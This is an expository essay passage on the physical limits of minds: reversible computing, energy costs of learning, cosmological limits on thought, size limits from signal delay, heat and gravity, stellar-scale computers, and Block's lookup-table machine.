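An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and throws the charge away to return to 0. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, uses reversible logic and a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator recovers part of the energy for the next cycle. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible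 Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder on the chip and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, the adder saved 29 per cent, which agrees with the Science News figure.

Adding numbers is much simpler than running an AI system. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that her engineers had kept the logic simple to concentrate on the resonator. They intended the second chip to compete with ordinary ones on performance, power and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept, not products for sale. Vaire says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years", but these results can't yet support that prediction.

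Ordinary chips use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, mostly to move charge around. Ice River saves some of that energy, but the tests also don't show that a chip can compute using less energy than the limit.

### Trading power for hardware

Ice River wastes less energy partly because its voltages change gradually. FirstPrinciples explains that slower signals, with gentler changes in voltage, give off less heat. Molecular computers behave similarly. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) describes a kind of friction in which the entropy an operation produces is inversely proportional to the time it takes, so an operation that takes twice as long produces half as much entropy.

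This means that a designer can save energy by using more hardware. Suppose a device performs r operations a second and each one uses energy ar, where a is a constant. The device's power is then ar². If N such devices share a total power P,

P = N · a · r²

so each device runs at r = √(P/aN). Together they perform

R = N · r = √(NP/a)

operations a second. With four times as many devices on the same power, each runs at half the speed, but together they do twice as much computation. To do ten times as much on the same power, the designer needs a hundred times as many devices.

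The formula, P = aR²/N, also shows that doubling the number of devices halves the power needed for the same amount of computation. Earley gives the same example in FirstPrinciples, where a chip running at half speed uses a quarter of the power. Two such chips therefore do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power. She writes "energy", but the figure of a quarter applies to power, because at half speed each operation uses half as much energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second.

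Power and matter can therefore replace each other. If a mind has a fixed power supply and its programs and devices can't be improved, it needs more hardware to compute more. With fixed hardware and spare power, it can compute more by running faster, but doubling its output takes four times the power. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) finds a related pattern for whole machines, in which the rate of reversible computing grows as √(AV), where A is the surface area through which power enters and heat leaves, and V is the volume that the hardware fills.

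The gain from extra hardware doesn't continue for ever. Every device wastes some power merely by being switched on, and some of its bits go wrong while they wait. If this costs each device a constant power s, then

P = N · (a · r² + s)

and total computation reaches a maximum when N = P/2s. By then half the power goes on keeping the devices in working order, and adding more of them reduces the machine's output. Bennett and colleagues make the same point about a single operation. A slow operation loses less to friction but gives errors more time to build up, so some speed between the extremes uses the least energy.

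Slower devices also delay work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a tenth of a job's running time goes on serial steps and the rest divides perfectly among the devices, which all run at the same speed throughout. With four times the hardware on the same total power, the serial part takes twice as long and the parallel part half as long, so the job takes 65 per cent of its original time. Nine times the hardware reduces this to 60 per cent, the minimum. With more than 81 times the hardware, the job takes longer than it did originally. A mind that has to reason in long chains would therefore gain much less from using more, slower devices than one whose work splits easily into parts.

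### The cost of learning

A mind uses energy to learn as well as to compute. In a February 2026 paper, Takahashi and Hayashi calculate the least heat a learner must give off to gain information about the world. They call the hidden structure of an environment Z, which includes things like the causes of what the learner observes. Processing a batch of data changes the learner's internal state, and ΔI is the number of bits about Z in the new state that were not in the old one.

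Their argument has two steps. The learner finds out about Z only through the data, so it can't gain more bits about Z than it gains about the data. A result that Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert proved in 2017 then limits how much it can gain about the data, according to how much entropy the process produces. Together these give

ΔI ≤ (ΔS + Q/T) / (k ln 2)

where ΔS is the change in the learner's own entropy and Q is the heat it gives off. If the learner uses the same memory again and again, its entropy doesn't change on average, so ΔS is zero. Takahashi and Hayashi call this a closed cycle. Each bit learned then costs at least kT ln 2, and at 300 kelvin a joule can pay for no more than 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

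They also describe a case where learning seems to use no energy. The environment contains n bits, and the learner has n bits of memory, all set to 0. The learner goes through the environment one bit at a time, flipping the matching bit in its memory whenever the environment's bit is 1. Its memory ends up as a perfect copy of the environment. The learner could undo each step by repeating it, so the process can give off as little heat as one likes if it runs slowly enough.

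This is possible because the entropy of the blank memory can rise from zero to as much as nk ln 2. ΔS then meets the whole requirement, and Q can be close to zero. Takahashi and Hayashi conclude that any account of the energy used in learning must include the energy needed to prepare blank memory.

A mind could save energy by storing unwanted bits instead of erasing them, but the memory would take a lot of matter to save little energy. A mind that produced 10^20 unwanted bits a second, and stored each on a single atom, would fill a kilogram of memory in about 28 hours. At room temperature, it could erase all of those bits with as little as 29 kilojoules, the energy in less than two grams of sugar.

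Known learners are far from the limit. At kT ln 2 a bit, writing the 8 × 10^16 bits in Izhikevich's brain simulation would take about 0.2 millijoules, which a brain uses in roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second. Takahashi and Hayashi also compare two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on the same text. They estimate that training the larger one took 4.4 billion joules more. The larger model can compress a test stream of a billion tokens (words or parts of words) into about 450 million fewer bits. The extra training gained about 0.1 bits a joule, which is more than a billion trillion times below the limit. A test stream ten times as long would give a figure ten times as high, but even a very different length would leave an enormous gap.

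### Waiting for a colder universe

Because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, a mind could erase more bits with the same energy by waiting for its surroundings to cool. Space is now at about 2.7 kelvin and gets colder as the universe expands. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, calculate that a mass equal to the Sun's, converted entirely into energy, would supply enough energy for about 7 × 10^69 erasures at today's temperature.

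The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life could use the cooling of the universe to think forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, and that a copy at half the temperature would think at half the speed. Each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, so the energy it needs is proportional to temperature. Since the rate of thought is also proportional to temperature, a mind's power use is proportional to the square of its temperature.

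Cooling down isn't enough on its own, because Dyson showed that the heat a body can radiate into space falls with the cube of its temperature. Below a certain temperature, a mind would produce heat faster than it could get rid of it. His solution was for the mind to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiators went on shedding heat. In his example, temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The total number of thoughts then grows as t^(1/4), without limit, while the total energy used stays finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules to last forever, which is as much as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

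Memory was harder to provide, because a fixed number of atoms can store only a fixed number of digital bits. Dyson's immortals would eventually have to forget old experiences to make room for new ones. He suggested storing memories in continuous quantities instead, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars moved apart, they could measure the angle to more and more digits. This memory would keep growing, but ever more slowly, as the logarithm of time. On Dyson's assumptions, a fixed amount of matter could therefore support endless thinking.

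Krauss and Starkman replied that the universe will not keep cooling forever. Its expansion appears to be accelerating, and if a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space) is the cause, space will always contain faint radiation. Sandberg and colleagues put its temperature at about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. A mind can't stay colder than this without using energy for refrigeration, so every thought requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Ćirković and Radujkov reject Dyson's scheme for the same reason.

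Krauss and Starkman think hibernation would fail even without this floor. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Reversible computing wouldn't let the mind last forever either. A limited amount of matter can hold only a limited memory, so the mind must eventually erase something to take in anything new, which uses energy. A mind that only rearranged the same data forever might avoid this, but Krauss and Starkman don't consider that life. They still allow that life with a metabolism like ours could last more than 10^50 years.

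According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson later accepted that his plan fails if the expansion keeps accelerating, but he maintained that the core of his argument could still hold for analog computers. The case against endless thought is strong if the acceleration continues and minds are digital. It is less clear whether an analog mind could think forever, because Krauss and Starkman's argument about memory assumes that a finite system has a finite number of states.

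Because the universe will never cool below a certain temperature, thinking can't go on forever, but a civilisation could still do more of it by waiting. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a joule will erase about 10^30 times as many bits once the universe reaches its final temperature, in roughly 1.4 trillion years. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. They suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations are aestivating, or lying dormant through a warm period, until computation takes less energy.

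The full gain from waiting would be almost useless in practice, because a civilisation the size of a galaxy supercluster, running near the final temperature, would need about 10^17 years to get rid of the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^−8 kelvin more realistic. At that temperature the civilisation could run on 10^10 watts, similar to a large power station today, and make about 10^93 erasures before its energy ran out. Waiting wouldn't increase its memory in the same way. They estimate that a supercluster's 10^43 kilograms could store at most about 10^69 bits, because matter comes in separate particles.

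Bennett and colleagues reject the aestivation hypothesis's reason for waiting. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit when the heat goes into surroundings at temperature T, and the hypothesis assumes that those surroundings must be the cosmic background. But the universe contains plenty of matter that is not yet in equilibrium and can still take in entropy. For example, if one body is hotter than another, an engine running between them can power erasures and put the entropy into the cooler body until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how far the two bodies' total entropy was initially below its maximum, not on the temperature of space.

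A civilisation therefore loses nothing by erasing bits now instead of later, as long as it keeps the entropy in matter it controls. Bennett and colleagues agree that once it had taken over all the matter it could reach and brought it to a single temperature, it would do better to wait for space to cool. Its only source of work would then be heat flowing from that matter into space, and using up the temperature difference at once would power fewer erasures. In their model, a body 100 times as hot as space can power about 14 times as many erasures as a body only ten times as hot.

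The criticism by Bennett and colleagues looks sound because it uses only the second law and the fact that stars and planets are not all at the same temperature. Sandberg and colleagues treat matter as a source of memory and fuel. Bennett and colleagues add that it can absorb the entropy from erased bits, so a civilisation that wanted to compute more would have a reason to gather matter even if it already had plenty of energy.

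### Erasures and intelligence

A mind that runs on power P and gives off its heat at temperature T can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits a second. This limit doesn't depend on mass, so it is the same for a one-kilogram brain and a one-tonne computer that each run on 20 watts at 300 kelvin.

The Landauer limit also doesn't determine how much a mind can achieve with its erasures. If the slow route-planning program erases one bit for each of the 2.4 billion billion orders it tries, it must give off at least 7 millijoules of heat at room temperature. If the better program erases one bit for each of its 420 million steps, the minimum is about a trillionth of a joule. A reversible version would need to use energy only for the blank memory that holds its answer. The order of 20 stops fits into 62 bits, so the minimum is about 2 × 10^−19 joules. All three programs find the same route, but the minimum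 heat for the first is about 40 million billion times that for the last. The limit therefore restricts how fast a mind can erase bits on a given power supply, but it doesn't set a maximum intelligence for a kilogram of matter.

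## How signal delay, heat and gravity limit the size of one mind

A mind that gains matter usually takes up more space, so signals take longer to travel between its parts. This delay, or latency, matters more the faster the parts work. In a tenth of a second, a neuron that fires 100 times a second can fire ten times, while a chip that completes a billion steps a second can complete a hundred million.

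Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures latency by the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

The length is the distance across the system, and the cycle time is the time one part takes to complete a basic step. S is therefore the number of steps a part can complete while a signal crosses the system. Sandberg takes a brain to be 0.1 metres long, with signals travelling at 100 metres a second and a cycle time of a thousandth of a second, which makes S equal to 1. His later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, assumes slower neurons and a range of delays, and gives the brain an S between 0.1 and 10. It puts a microprocessor at about 0.3. Brains and chips run at very different speeds, but a signal takes few cycles to cross either.

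### The largest mind that can stay in step

Suppose every part of a mind has to hear from every other part within one cycle. The farthest points in a sphere of radius R are 2R apart, so a signal at the speed of light, c, takes 2R/c to travel between them. This can't be longer than the cycle time t, which gives

R ≤ ct/2

If a part has to send a request and get the reply within the same cycle, the limit is half as large, or ct/4.

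| Cycle time | Cycles per second | Largest radius | Largest radius with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond (10^−15 s) | 10^15 | 0.15 micrometres | 0.075 micrometres |
| 1 nanosecond (10^−9 s) | 10^9 | 15 centimetres | 7.5 centimetres |
| 0.04 seconds | 25 | 6,000 kilometres | 3,000 kilometres |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 | 15,000 kilometres | 7,500 kilometres |

The third row is for a mind slightly smaller than the Earth. The last row is based on Sandberg's observation that a human mind takes a tenth of a second or more to act as a whole. A mind like ours could therefore be 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the width of the Earth, before signal delays slowed it down.

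The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up. Bostrom's emulated brain, running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, could be 3 kilometres across. At a million times human speed, the limit is 30 metres. A sphere that wide and as dense as water would still have a mass of about 14,000 tonnes, as much as ten million human brains. But the maximum volume falls with the cube of the speed, so a mind that runs ten times as fast can keep only a thousandth as many parts of the same size synchronized.

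Matter added beyond the limit can still do useful work, but the designer has to choose between slowing the whole mind down and letting distant parts run unsynchronized.

### Heat and the size of a mind

A mind produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Let P be the heat in watts from each cubic metre. A sphere of radius R then produces (4/3)πR³P watts. A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8, so the sphere can lose 4πR²σT⁴ watts. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius:

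R = 3σT⁴/P

This assumes that the sphere radiates into cold space and that heat moves easily from its centre to its surface.

Sandberg takes 3,600 kelvin as the highest temperature molecular matter can reach without melting. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, his assumption for present-day processors, the largest sphere that would not melt has a radius of 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, the radius is 2 kilometres.

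These figures are generous, because no brain could work at 3,600 kelvin. Sandberg's 1999 paper used about 1,000 kelvin for molecular machines, and at that temperature the 2-kilometre radius shrinks to 12 metres. At 300 kelvin it is 10 centimetres.

Heat therefore limits the size of a mind with a brain's power density much more than delay does. Even at 3,600 kelvin, its radius can't exceed 2 kilometres, while the delay limit at human speed is 15,000 kilometres. Running the mind a million times faster reduces the delay limit to 15 metres, but if each operation uses the same energy, it also produces a million times as much heat per cubic metre, which reduces the heat limit to 2 millimetres. To be as large as delay allows, the mind would have to use 7,500 times less energy per operation, whereas faster devices tend to use more.

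Slower devices allow a much larger mind. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers logic made of quantum dots, tiny structures that can each hold a single electron. At full speed, this logic would give off about 62,000 watts per cubic metre, and a sphere at 3,600 kelvin could shed that heat only if its radius were 470 metres or less. At 3 per cent of full speed, each cubic metre gives off a thousandth as much heat, so the radius can reach 470 kilometres. The larger sphere contains a billion times as much matter and does about 30 million times as much computation, though each kilogram does less.

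The larger sphere is also less unified. Its cycle is about 32 times as long, so the region that can stay in step has a radius about 32 times as large. But the sphere's own radius is 1,000 times as large, so it contains about 30,000 times as many separate regions as before.

A mind can also pump coolant through its interior and shed the heat from radiators much larger than its own surface. But the pipes take up space, and those near the surface have to carry the heat from everything beneath them. In Sandberg's model of such a sphere, once the sphere is large, the volume left for computing grows only with the square of its radius. For a sphere of quantum dots with a radius of one kilometre, running at full speed, his formula leaves about 20 million cubic metres for computing, or 0.5 per cent of the total. (He gives 7.7 million, which doesn't match the formula.) At 3 per cent of full speed,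 the share rises to 86 per cent, so the slower sphere does more than five times as much computation.

Pumping also takes power. Robert Bradbury, an advocate of star-sized computers, estimated in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, a 1999 mailing-list post, that a planet-sized computer would use more than 99.999 per cent of its power to circulate coolant. He gave no calculation, and his figure does not cover superfluid coolants, which flow without friction. If he is even roughly right, a planet-sized mind must produce very little heat.

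### Gravity and wiring

A large solid mind also has to support its own weight. The pressure at the centre of a ball with density ρ is

p = 2πGρ²R²/3

where G is the gravitational constant. Sandberg estimates that the chemical bonds in diamond would fail at about 1.6 × 10^11 newtons per square metre, or 1.6 million atmospheres. This gives a solid diamond ball a maximum radius of 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's, and a mass of about 2.3 Earths. A ball half as dense could have twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

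The estimate is rough and applies only to parts that rest on one another, so it doesn't cover machines that orbit a star. Sandberg also suggests using rotation, electric charge or streams of magnetic pellets to hold up a heavy structure, and he finds no physical limit on the size of a system whose forces balance.

Wiring is a harder problem to solve. In an appendix, Sandberg designs a planet-sized mind called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its nodes are computers 0.3 millimetres across. Light travels that distance in one picosecond (10^−12 seconds), which is also the nodes' switching time. Each node has 100 links, of which on average 99 go to neighbours and one goes to a remote part of the ball. Messages between distant nodes pass through a short chain of other nodes.

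Even so few long links fill nearly the whole ball. The number of nodes that could fit in a ball of radius R grows as R³ and the length of a long link grows as R, so the volume of wiring needed would grow as R⁴, faster than the volume of the ball. In Zeus, the wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, which all fit into a surface layer 1,350 metres deep. On the same assumptions, a ball about 4 kilometres in radius would be half wiring. In much larger balls, the number of nodes grows only as R², so doubling Zeus's radius would take eight times the matter but provide four times as many nodes.

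Zeus also has to stay cold, and at 4 kelvin it can radiate about 10^10 watts, enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second. Sandberg's volumes imply about 5 × 10^28 nodes (his total of 5 × 10^37 can't be right). Each node could switch a trillion times a second but erase only about 5,000 bits in that time, so nearly all of Zeus's computing would have to be reversible.

### When one mind becomes a society

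A node in Zeus can complete about 30 billion steps while a signal travels from the centre to the surface. Sandberg describes two other designs with even longer delays relative to their speed. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. Chronos is a ball of quark matter far denser than an atomic nucleus, and it would collapse if it weren't spinning extremely fast.

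| Design | Radius | Cycle time | Delay ratio S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 0.1 metres across | 10^−3 seconds | about 1 |
| Zeus | 9,000 kilometres | 10^−12 seconds | 4 × 10^10 |
| Uranos | 150 million kilometres | 10^−12 seconds | 6.7 × 10^14 |
| Chronos | 100 kilometres | about 10^−24 seconds | 3 × 10^20 |

Chronos is much smaller than Zeus but has a far higher ratio because its parts are so fast. So compressing a mind makes it more unified only if its parts speed up by a smaller factor than its width shrinks.

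Sandberg argues that a mind doesn't have to keep all its parts synchronized. If it did, none of these designs could be one mind at full speed. The human brain is a hierarchy in which fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower, higher-level systems intervene to regulate them. People often believe they consciously started actions that lower systems had begun several hundred milliseconds earlier, and they still experience themselves as one mind after surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's two halves. Sandberg conjectures that a hierarchy with more levels could unify a much larger mind. Its highest levels would be slow but would perceive themselves as acting in real time.

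The comparison shows that a slow system can use parts that run faster than it does. The evidence about experience is weaker. Feeling like a single mind is poor evidence of being one if people wrongly take credit for what their lower systems do.

The astronomer Gregory Laughlin, writing in Nautilus, counts how many times a signal could cross a brain during a lifetime. A signal crosses a human brain in about a millisecond, so a human life contains around two trillion crossings. Light takes about 8.3 hours to cross Neptune's orbit, so a mind the size of the solar system would need almost two billion years for the same number of crossings. Laughlin says it would need longer than the age of the universe, but that is true only for a system about seven times as wide. He concludes that anything much larger than a star has not had time to think as much as a person does in a lifetime.

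Laughlin's count leaves out the thinking that happens while messages cross the system. In Sandberg's scheme, the solar system could contain many modules up to 30,000 kilometres wide, each acting ten times a second. A module could act 300,000 times while a message crossed the system. The whole system could have at most three thoughts a day that drew on every module, but each could build on a huge amount of work by the modules.

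Whether that counts as one mind depends on the speed of the modules as well as the size of the system. A module running at human speed would wait about a working day for a signal from the other side. To a module running a million times faster, the same wait would feel like 950 years. By then, each module would have learned and decided so much on its own that it would be more like a country than a part of a brain. Sandberg's blog post calls a large hierarchical system a "civilization" with "individual members", and says the universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to the whole but seem frozen to its members.

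One of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind is that he can consult it whenever he needs to. This suggests a way to tell one mind from several. A module whose signals take eight hours to arrive meets the condition for a decision that takes a year, but not for one due in an hour. The same system can therefore be a single mind for slow problems and a society of minds for urgent ones. Adding matter more than a light-hour away gives the system another mind, but can't make the existing one any better at a problem due in an hour.

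### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

A planet-sized mind like Zeus is often called a Jupiter brain. Bradbury (1999) thought the idea obsolete, arguing in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

His alternative was the Matrioshka brain, a set of computing shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each outer shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. The shells are made of different materials to suit their temperatures. Bradbury estimated that a single shell would use about 30 per cent of the star's energy and a full set 80 to 90 per cent. The full set would have at least 1,000 trillion times the thinking capacity of all humanity. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999), his longer account of the design, carries a notice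 that it had not been peer reviewed. In the notice, Bradbury asks readers to cite the paper only if they can convince themselves it is accurate.

The physics of radiation undermines the case for nesting. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates how much computing a shell around a star can do if each operation erases a bit. Starlight arrives carrying relatively little entropy, and the shell sends the same energy out as cooler radiation, which carries more. The difference is the entropy that erasures can produce. For a star of luminosity L, surface temperature T* and radius R*, the maximum rate is

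r = (4L / 3kT* ln 2) · (√(R/R*) − 1)

where R is the radius of the shell. The total depends on what enters from the star and what leaves from the outermost surface. Inner shells can do some of the erasing, but they can't raise the total above what a single ideal shell of the outermost size could achieve. Wright finds little or no advantage in nesting.

He also finds that extra matter adds little computation. Far from the star, the erasure rate grows as the square root of the shell's radius R, while its area grows as R². A shell of the same thickness with four times the radius therefore needs 16 times the matter but erases only about twice as many bits. Wright concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot shell. His earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) pointed out that larger, cooler shells suit computing more than other uses, because they get more useful work from starlight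 and need less energy for each erasure. But it too found strongly diminishing returns.

Wright's result depends on an ideal engine. With one, a shell as far out as the Earth could convert 93 per cent of the starlight into work, which leaves little for a second shell. If real engines reached only Bradbury's 30 per cent, outer shells would have more waste energy to use. Wright's limit also leaves open how much a reversible machine could compute.

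Signal delay is also a problem for every design on this scale. Sandberg calculated that a single shell around the Sun could erase the most bits at a radius of 629 light-hours, more than 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A message would take 52 days to cross it. He considered the shell impractical because of this delay and the matter it would need.

Bradbury accepted that growth has diminishing returns and that communication might matter more than raw computing. He thought a Jupiter brain might be faster on some problems but a Matrioshka brain was better for the largest ones. This claim is easier to defend than his estimate of a Matrioshka brain's total capacity, which doesn't show how well the shells could work together.

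### The case for compact minds

The same limits suggest that a powerful mind should be small. A smaller mind exchanges signals faster, needs less wiring and sheds its heat more easily. Sandberg concludes in a blog post that processors "tend to be hot and small", and that any planet-sized system would either compute reversibly or consist mostly of storage.

The argument is strong for long chains of reasoning in which every step draws on the whole mind, but weaker for work that divides into parts. For example, a job might need 1,000 exchanges of signals across the whole mind, with the rest of the work dividing perfectly. The exchanges would take about 7 microseconds in a mind with a radius of one metre, and about 7 seconds in one with a radius of 1,000 kilometres built from the same parts. The large mind has so much more hardware that it would do the rest of the job in almost no time, even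 if it could use only a tiny fraction of its volume for computing. It would therefore finish first if the job would take the small mind more than about 7 seconds. If the job needed a billion exchanges, the large mind would spend 77 days on them, and would finish first only if the rest of the job would take the small mind at least that long.

A compact mind also has limited memory, but it can keep anything it doesn't need immediately in distant storage. Sandberg suggests surrounding a hot, busy swarm like Uranos with cold bodies like Zeus to serve as archives. The size of such a mind depends on whether we count the archives, which could weigh as much as several planets even if the processor is small.

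### The transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart takes the case for compactness furthest. *The transcension hypothesis*, his 2012 paper in *Acta Astronautica*, proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", using less and less space, time, energy and matter for the same computation, and eventually reach something like a black hole. IEET's *The Transcension Hypothesis* reports that Smart rejects the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, and prefers the physicist John Barrow's scale, which ranks them by the size of the smallest things they can engineer.

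*The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”* (Messerly, 2016) presents the idea as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when some estimates suggest there should be many. If they all turn inward, we can no longer see them.

The hypothesis can explain the silence only if it holds for almost every civilisation, since a single one that spread across the galaxy could be visible to all the others. In his abstract, quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), Smart treats civilisations that stay in outer space as rare developmental failures. He infers this from an analogy with biology, in which embryos of the same species develop in much the same way. But natural selection has shaped how embryos develop over many generations, and nobody has observed even one civilisation complete the course he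 describes.

Physics also makes it hard to save matter, space, time and energy all at once. Today's chips can become smaller, faster and more energy-efficient together because they are far from the physical limits. Closer to those limits, saving energy takes more devices or more time, and packing fast devices into less space makes it harder to remove heat.

Smart's destination, a black hole, even gives a civilisation a reason to collect matter. The number of bits a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so doubling the mass quadruples the bits. It also makes the black hole last eight times as long, though each bit flips half as often. If black holes can compute at all, a civilisation that valued memory or a long life would want the largest one it could make.

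Compact minds could want more matter for other reasons. Sandberg argues that when parts of a civilisation compete for resources, each has an incentive to expand, and their growth creates new demands. More efficient minds would not end this competition, because a civilisation could use what it saved to run more of them. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a proposal by Laughlin and his colleagues to compute in the dusty wind from an ageing star. They start from the idea that any rapidly growing civilisation will eventually have trouble powering its computation.

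Sandberg's argument assumes competition, so a civilisation without it, or one that had agreed to limit its numbers, might stop growing. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart describes each civilisation's science as finite and incomplete, and supposes that those that reach the black-hole-like state would compare what they had learned. A civilisation could therefore need more matter to support a larger population, or more knowledge from other civilisations, even if none of its minds would benefit from being larger.

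## Whether a small machine can do what a large one does

A compact mind may be able to solve the same problems as a large one. A small processor can run any program that a large computer can, given enough memory and time. Computer scientists call this universality.

### One processor for every program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple kind of computer, the Turing machine. It has a processor with a fixed list of rules and a tape of cells, each of which holds one symbol. At each step the processor reads a cell and follows the rules to write a symbol in it, move to a neighbouring cell and change its internal state. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other by reading a description of that machine from its tape and carrying out its steps one at a time. MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), a set of readings for a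 philosophy course, describes the universal machine as the essence of the programmable digital computer in mathematical form.

The universal machine's processor stays the same size whatever it runs. A person with a pencil, a rulebook and plenty of paper could also run any program, including one for a supercomputer, though it might take millions of years. (David Deutsch relies on universality when he argues that minds lack knowledge more than matter.)

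The conditions about time and memory can be hard to meet. Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP a second is probably enough to do what a brain does. At that rate, a processor that performs a billion FLOP a second would take about 12 days to do what a brain does in one second.

The slow processor would also need as much memory as a fast one. If it needed the 10,000 terabytes of Izhikevich's brain simulation, shrinking the processor would save little matter, because most of the matter is in the memory. A tiny machine can therefore run any program only if its memory isn't counted as part of the machine.

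### What fits in a small memory

A machine with m bits of memory, including those in its processor, has at most 2^m possible states. If it receives no input and takes no random steps, each state determines the next, so it will repeat itself forever once it returns to an earlier state. It can therefore take at most 2^m steps before it stops or starts to repeat. With 10 bits, that is 1,024 steps. With 100 bits, it is about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

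More often, a small memory fails because it can't hold what the machine needs to know. There are 2^m strings of m bits but only 2^m − 1 shorter ones, so no method of compression can shorten them all. No method can shorten as many as one in a thousand of them by more than 10 bits. A string is incompressible if no shorter program can produce it, and a memory of m bits can hold at most m bits of incompressible knowledge.

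A table of the squares of the first million numbers is easy to compress, because a one-line program can produce it. A list of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers has no pattern that a short program could use, so it needs about 33 bits per number, or about 4 megabytes in total. A machine with 3 megabytes of memory can't store that list, however long it works.

### A machine that converses from a table

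A large enough memory can take the place of reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy.

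Block's machine has a table containing a sensible reply to everything a questioner could say at every point in a conversation of up to an hour. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the matching reply. It could pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to them, yet it does no reasoning. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent, and therefore that behaviour alone can't show that something is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects his argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

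The machine would need an enormous amount of matter, whoever is right about intelligence. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, or roughly five bits per word. A questioner who types n characters can therefore take the conversation in about 2^n plausible directions, and the table needs a separate entry for each. Every extra word makes the table about 32 times as large. It would have about 10^15 entries after ten words, and about 10^18,000 after an hour of questions at 200 words a minute.

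Shieber calculated when such a table would outgrow the universe. He supposed that space could store one bit in every cube 10^−35 metres wide, the scale at which physicists expect space to break down. This gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. He took the volume of the accessible universe to be at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could store 10^184 bits. He rounded this up to 10^200. The table reaches that size after about 670 characters, or 140 words.

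| Memory available | Bits | Questioner's words before the table fills it | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilogram, one bit per atom | 10^25 | 17 | 5 seconds |
| All ordinary matter in the observable universe, one bit per atom | 10^78 | 52 | 16 seconds |
| The universe, by the holographic principle | 10^120 | 80 | 24 seconds |
| The universe, by Shieber's rounded estimate | 10^200 | 140 | 42 seconds |
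| A universe with 1,000 more zeros in its capacity | 10^1,200 | 800 | 4 minutes |

These figures make the table look more feasible than it would be, since they allow only one bit for each reply. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, under the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside is divided.

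A smaller table could still pass by luck if the judge asked only what it covered, but Shieber shows that this is very unlikely. Suppose a judge holds 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with a machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible ones. The chance that it replies sensibly in more than 750 of the 1,000 is less than about 1 in 10^27. A machine that does this well almost certainly has a general ability to converse. If the conversations last a minute, no table that fits in the universe could give it that ability.

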